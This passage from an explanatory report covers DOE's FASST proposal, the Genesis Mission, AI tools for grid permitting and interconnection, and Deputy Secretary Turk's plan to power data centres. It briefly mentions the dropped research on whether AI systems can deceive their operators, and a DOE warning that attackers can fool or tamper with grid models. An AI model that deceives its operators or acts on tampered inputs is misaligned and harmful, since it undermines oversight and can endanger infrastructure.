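Gleason and Kaushik broadly agreed with Fu. But none of the three witnesses came from NSF, and two worked for DOE or one of its laboratories. Summit is good evidence that the agencies could cooperate on a small scale, though a programme costing $2.4 billion a year might still have competed with NSF for the same funds.

In September 2024 DOE asked the public how it should run FASST. In their replies, Public Knowledge, in *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for* (2024), and Mozilla (2024) saw the initiative as a chance to build AI infrastructure that served the public. SIIA also supported FASST, but argued that DOE could not reach the scale it wanted without renting computers from commercial cloud companies. SIIA's members include software companies, so this was partly a sales pitch, but Stevens's estimate that the models could fill both exascale machines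 gave the argument some support.

DOE reopened the comment period on 13 December 2024, citing "overwhelming public interest" (Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024)). The administration that had proposed FASST was due to leave office less than six weeks later.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its director is Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. The order focuses on six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.

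| | FASST | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Build AI models for science, energy and security | Double US scientific productivity |
| Legal basis | DOE proposal; the bill failed | Executive order |
| Public money | $2.4 billion a year in the original bill; no separate budget | Includes a $293 million research call |
| Partners | Planned work with companies and universities | Early agreements with 24 organisations; over $800 million in promised support |
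| Safety | One of the four pillars, plus a risk programme in the bill | Rules on data security and access; no equivalent risk programme |
| Results | A roadmap and public comments | A platform demonstration and nearly 300 selected projects |

Much of FASST survived. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave DOE $150 million to prepare laboratory data for AI and begin work on scientific models. That November, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) asked for advice on setting up a consortium of public and private bodies to organise the data. This is close to FASST's data pillar. The computing pillar continued through new machines built with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. An "American Science Cloud" will distribute models and data to researchers (AIP's FYI).

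The biggest change was in the role of companies. The 24 organisations named in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations to Advance the Genesis* (2026) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million. These commitments are not a public budget, but they partly meet the objection that DOE could never afford this work alone. They also move the programme away from the public infrastructure that Mozilla and Public Knowledge had hoped for.

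Safety is no longer a separate goal under the Genesis order. The order requires DOE to protect data and control who uses the platform, but it has no programme like the bill's to study whether AI systems can deceive their operators or help make weapons. DOE's nuclear-risk tests with Anthropic began before the public launch of FASST and did not depend on FASST or Genesis.

Results have come more slowly than announcements. In February 2026 Gil told FedScoop that DOE would show "quite a lot of results this year". DOE named 26 scientific challenges that month and offered $293 million for research in March, according to MeriTalk. It showed a video of the Genesis platform at a Washington summit on 22 July, after what FedScoop (2026) called "several delays and false starts". About 278 teams were due to get access to the platform's computers and AI agents.

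On the same day, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected to* (2026) reported nearly 300 selected projects across all 50 states. NASA and the Defense Department also joined the mission that month, according to Aerospace Corporation's *NASA, DOD and Others Join Energy Department-Led Genesis Mission* (2026).

Gil has told a House committee that DOE supercomputers can already run some experiments on their own and adjust them in response to the results. That is a step towards the automated laboratories in the 2023 report. But the teams chosen in July have had only a few months to work, and scientific productivity is hard to measure, so it is too early to say whether Genesis is on course to double it.

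Turk does not appear to have commented publicly on Genesis, which began ten months after he left office.

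## How did Turk propose to power AI, and what could AI do for the grid?

Turk expected AI to help engineers plan and run the electricity grid. AI also uses a great deal of electricity. After leaving office, he told Congress that to supply it, the country should keep subsidies for new power projects, speed up permits and open federal land to data centres. He argued that solar, wind and batteries would be the quickest sources.

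### AI for permits and grid connection

In April 2024 DOE published *AI for Energy*, the grid report that Executive Order 14110 required. Keith Benes, Joshua Porterfield and Charles Yang wrote the report, which covers uses of AI in planning and running the grid, permitting new projects, and preparing the grid for shocks such as storms.

Turk later cited dynamic line rating to the House as an example from planning. This method uses software to predict from the weather how much electricity a power line can safely carry. A line can carry more on a cold, windy day because the air cools the wire, but many operators apply one cautious limit for a whole season. Predicting the limit lets them send more electricity through the lines they already have.

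A DOE risk assessment from the same month warned that models can fail by accident, that attackers can fool them or use AI of their own, and that someone can tamper with the software before a utility installs it. Accidental failures are a particular worry in extreme weather, which is rare in the training data and is when operators most need good advice.

In the Senate in 2023, Murkowski asked Turk whether AI could shorten the wait for a permit. Turk answered "Absolutely," explaining that the government had a "treasure trove of data" from earlier applications, according to Rev's transcript. Murkowski replied that parts of Alaska lack even basic maps, so a model might work poorly for the state. Turk agreed that AI is only as good as its data.

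By the time Turk left office, DOE was funding PermitAI, a tool that helps with the environmental reviews federal law often requires for major projects. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) reported $10 million in new funding for it. For a new transmission line, such software could find earlier reviews of similar lines, produce a template, fill it in from approved sources and check the draft against them. A specialist would then correct the draft.

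The measured benefit so far is modest. According to DOE slides, 19 experts assessed AI agents on a range of drafting tasks and found that the agents could save as much as one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of a section's drafting time. Agencies also spend time on field surveys, consultation and public comments. If drafting took one year of a four-year review, a 15% saving would bring the permit forward by less than two months. A researcher on the project told PNNL (2026) that the systems "still require human oversight".

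Senator Angus King of Maine asked Turk about the interconnection queue, the waiting list of power projects applying to connect to the grid. King thought connecting a project was largely an engineering question, so AI should be able to help. Turk agreed, and mentioned i2X, a DOE programme that brings grid operators together to work on software and other fixes. He also pointed to new federal rules that favour projects ready to build over those that applied first.

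When a solar farm applies to connect to the grid, engineers add it to a computer model of the network and simulate how power would flow on hot afternoons, on winter nights and after the sudden loss of a major line. If a line would overload, they work out what new equipment would prevent this and how much each project must pay. Some developers drop out because of the cost, and the engineers may then have to repeat the work for the remaining projects.

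An AI model trained on thousands of past simulations could estimate power flows much faster and pick out the cases most likely to cause trouble. Engineers could then run full simulations of those cases. The model might miss an overload, so engineers would also need to check some of the cases it classified as safe.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, has published figures that could serve as a baseline. According to its *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), the main studies for one group of projects took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in three successive phases, or about 15 months for a project that went through all three. The group shrank from 306 projects to 130 during the process.

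PJM is working with Google and Tapestry, a grid software venture owned by Google's parent company, on AI tools for these studies. In the central United States, the grid operator SPP and the manufacturer Hitachi say their system will cut study-analysis times by 80%, according to RTO Insider's *SPP, Hitachi Partner to Use AI in Clearing GI Queue*. Both projects are promising, but the 80% cut is a target. Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* recommends automating the studies, as long as customers can see how the software reached its answers and can reproduce them.

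The queues have changed a lot without much help from AI. S&P Global (2026) found that PJM's active queue had fallen from 424 gigawatts to 31 by June 2026, and attributed much of the change across the country to new rules. But projects can leave the queue without being built. About 54 gigawatts of projects have finished PJM's studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements, but they still need permits, equipment and finance. Developers also give up on projects. Interconnection.fyi's *GridTracker Update* recorded a net 28.3 gigawatts leaving SPP's queue in one period in 2026.

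A working group of DOE's outside advisers accepted a similar limit. Its report (DOE, 2024) focused on speeding up existing procedures and did not propose changing them. AI can shorten the paperwork and calculations, but it can't supply transformers or secure bank loans.

### Data centres as a new load

While Turk was in office, other DOE officials spoke prominently about data centres' demand for power. Fu, of DOE's AI office, was relaxed about it, saying in Axios' *Rise in energy demand ‘has been planned for,’ DOE leader says* (2024) that new factories and electrification were also raising demand, and that DOE's clean energy goals required the increase.

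Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm was more worried about who would pay. *Granholm* (Dabbs, 2024) reports that she urged AI companies to provide clean power for their own sites and warned that communities would refuse data centres if "everyday citizens" had to cover the extra cost.

In January 2025, Turk advised the incoming Trump team, "Don't start taking tools off the table" (Marshall, 2025, *Biden DOE’s No. 2 talks Trump team, climate law and next steps*). He used almost the same phrase in his House testimony of 9 April 2025, referring to ways of adding electricity for AI. He wanted as many data centres as possible in the United States, especially those that train the most advanced models, partly because the government could then set guardrails for them.

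Turk took his main forecast from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the laboratory expected them to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Turk gave only the 12% figure in his one-page summary. These figures also include data centres used for purposes other than AI, such as video streaming and cryptocurrency.

Turk also said that forecasts of five-year growth in US electricity demand had risen from 23 gigawatts to 128 in two years. The forecasts include demand from factories, vehicles and buildings, and may count some data centres more than once because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. If utilities build plants for customers who never arrive, everyone else may have to pay for them, which is close to what Granholm feared.

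### The three-part plan

**Tax credits, grants and loans.** Turk's first concern was two tax credits, 45Y and 48E, named after their sections of the tax code. A developer can claim 45Y for each unit of electricity a new plant generates, or 48E for a share of the cost of building it. Both are open to any technology that meets a limit on greenhouse gas emissions, so they cover nuclear and geothermal plants as well as wind and solar.

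Turk said that repealing the credits would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year, and more than $400 in six states including Texas and New York. The estimate came from Energy Innovation, a think tank that supports clean energy policies. Turk also cited the Rhodium Group, a research firm, which put the cost at $111 to $184 a year by 2030, though its estimate included the effects of weaker pollution rules as well as the loss of credits. These figures measure what households pay for energy, and a full comparison would also count the taxes that pay for the credits.

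He also wanted to keep federal grants and loans. In January 2025 DOE had announced nearly $23 billion in conditional loans to utilities in 12 states, which would let them borrow more cheaply. Some of that money was for replacing gas pipelines, which may be worthwhile but does not supply electricity to new data centres. To support keeping the grants, he quoted letters from rural electricity cooperatives that were asking to keep theirs. One cooperative said its energy costs would rise by nearly 20% over 20 years without its grant. The cooperatives knew their own finances, but they also had a financial interest in keeping the grants.

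To speed up permitting, Turk backed the electricity provisions of the Energy Permitting Reform Act, a 2024 bill by Barrasso and Manchin that did not pass. He thought agencies could decide faster without weakening environmental protection, but he did not say in his testimony which steps they should shorten.

In January 2025, President Biden signed an order that aimed to put AI data centres on federal land and run them on clean power (Federal Register, 2025). Turk praised Chris Wright, the new Energy Secretary, for continuing the search for sites. Using federal land could save a developer months of searching for a site, though the site would still need a power supply.

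### Are solar, wind and batteries the quickest supply?

Turk told the House that wind, solar and storage could be built faster than gas plants, at least "over the near term". He quoted John Ketchum, the chief executive of NextEra Energy, who said a developer could build a wind project in 12 months, a storage facility in 15 and a solar project in 18. Ketchum expected a new gas plant to be ready in "2030 or later". Turk added that manufacturers of gas turbines had orders stretching beyond 2029.

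Ketchum also said that the cost of a gas plant had tripled. His company's last one, finished in 2022, cost about $785 per kilowatt, and he estimated that the same plant would now cost about $2,400 per kilowatt. At those rates, the price of a one-gigawatt plant would have risen from about $785 million to $2.4 billion.

NextEra is one of the country's largest developers of wind and solar power, so Ketchum had a commercial reason to make gas look slow and expensive. But the company also operates 26 gigawatts of gas plants, so he was well informed about them. His figures compare one finished plant with an estimate for another and leave out fuel costs.

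For an AI company, the delay probably matters more than the price. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, mostly for chips, so an extra $1.6 billion for its power plant adds relatively little to the total, but chips that sit idle without electricity lose value quickly.

The construction times leave out the wait for permits and grid connection, which can take longer than construction. A gigawatt of solar panels also produces far less electricity over a year than a one-gigawatt gas plant that runs day and night.

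In the forecast that Turk quoted, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expected 32 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025 to add 73 billion kilowatt-hours of generation that year. That averages only about 8.3 gigawatts over the year. A data centre that runs constantly would also need batteries or another source at night.

In the same forecast, coal generation rose by 39 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an increase more than half the size of solar's. The EIA expected utilities to run their existing coal plants more because of growing demand and expensive gas.

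S&P Global was also more cautious than Turk in its *US National Power Demand Study* (2025), a study for the clean power industry's trade group. It expected renewables to supply most of the new energy through 2040, with gas plants and batteries as essential backup. It saw few ways to meet rising demand in the next few years and singled out two: getting customers to use less power at busy times and building data centres beside power plants.

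### The case for gas and existing plants

Republicans at the hearing worried about reliability. Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota asked about the danger of closing dependable plants too early and the true cost of adding wind and solar to the grid, according to her office's *Fedorchak questions witnesses at Energy & Commerce hearing on American AI leadership* (2025). The quoted price of a solar farm usually leaves out the new lines and backup the grid needs. Turk partly agreed, and called for more storage, more transmission and "smart demand response", which means paying customers to use less power when supply is tight.

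Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, answered differently in the House's *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*, saying that demand had made gas plants more expensive and that the market would react. That is a reasonable forecast for the 2030s, but turbine makers need years to expand their factories.

The Trump administration's best answer to Turk was to stop closing old plants, which need no construction. In May 2025, DOE used emergency powers to keep a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, running past its planned closure. This is quick, but it preserves supply without adding any, and old coal plants are often costly to run and heavily polluting.

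James Danly, who succeeded Turk as deputy secretary, described the shortage that July. "If you have megawatts to sell, somebody's ready to buy them from you," he said, according to S&P Global. If he was right, the country could use gas and coal but also had little reason to discourage solar and wind.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Turk was right about which sources would grow fastest. According to the EIA, the United States added about 53 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, including about 27 of solar and 15 of batteries. Solar fell short of the 32 gigawatts in the forecast Turk had quoted.

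He was also broadly right about large gas turbines. In December 2025 the manufacturer GE Vernova expected to end the year with 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. Developers have still kept proposing gas plants. S&P Global (2026) reported in September that gas proposals had risen sharply in Texas and much of the West, and that developers in the Southeast had turned to gas. Solar, batteries and wind still made up about three-quarters of the 2026 queue in MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, and gas made up about 13%.

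Turk underestimated how quickly AI companies could get gas power by other means. When xAI built Colossus in Memphis in 2024, it brought in dozens of smaller mobile turbines instead of waiting for a conventional plant, and residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a grid connection and its own gas plant of about 360 megawatts. In Louisiana, regulators approved three new gas plants with a combined capacity of more than two gigawatts, largely to serve a Meta data centre. Solar and batteries have been the quickest way to add capacity to the national grid, but several of the largest AI sites have relied on gas.

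Congress rejected Turk's advice on tax credits for wind and solar. Under the tax law of July 2025, projects that had not started construction by 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Batteries, nuclear and geothermal plants kept their credits into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement.

His warning about household bills can't be tested yet, because many wind and solar projects started in time to keep the credits. Average residential electricity prices rose by about 5% in 2025, but the loss of credits can explain little of that. Data centres are a more likely cause in some regions. The price that PJM pays power plants to be available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the increase in costs to data centres.

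In the longer term, Turk hoped to use clean firm power, meaning low-carbon electricity available at any hour. He recommended geothermal plants, which Google and Meta were already backing, and nuclear power. The Trump administration has continued federal support for nuclear. According to DOE's *Powering America's AI Future*, the department has funded a $1.52 billion loan to restart the Palisades reactor in Michigan. In November 2025, it also lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which Turk had described as one of the nearest-term nuclear options for data centres. In December 2025, DOE chose two teams to share up to $800 million for early deployments of small reactors in Tennessee and Michigan.
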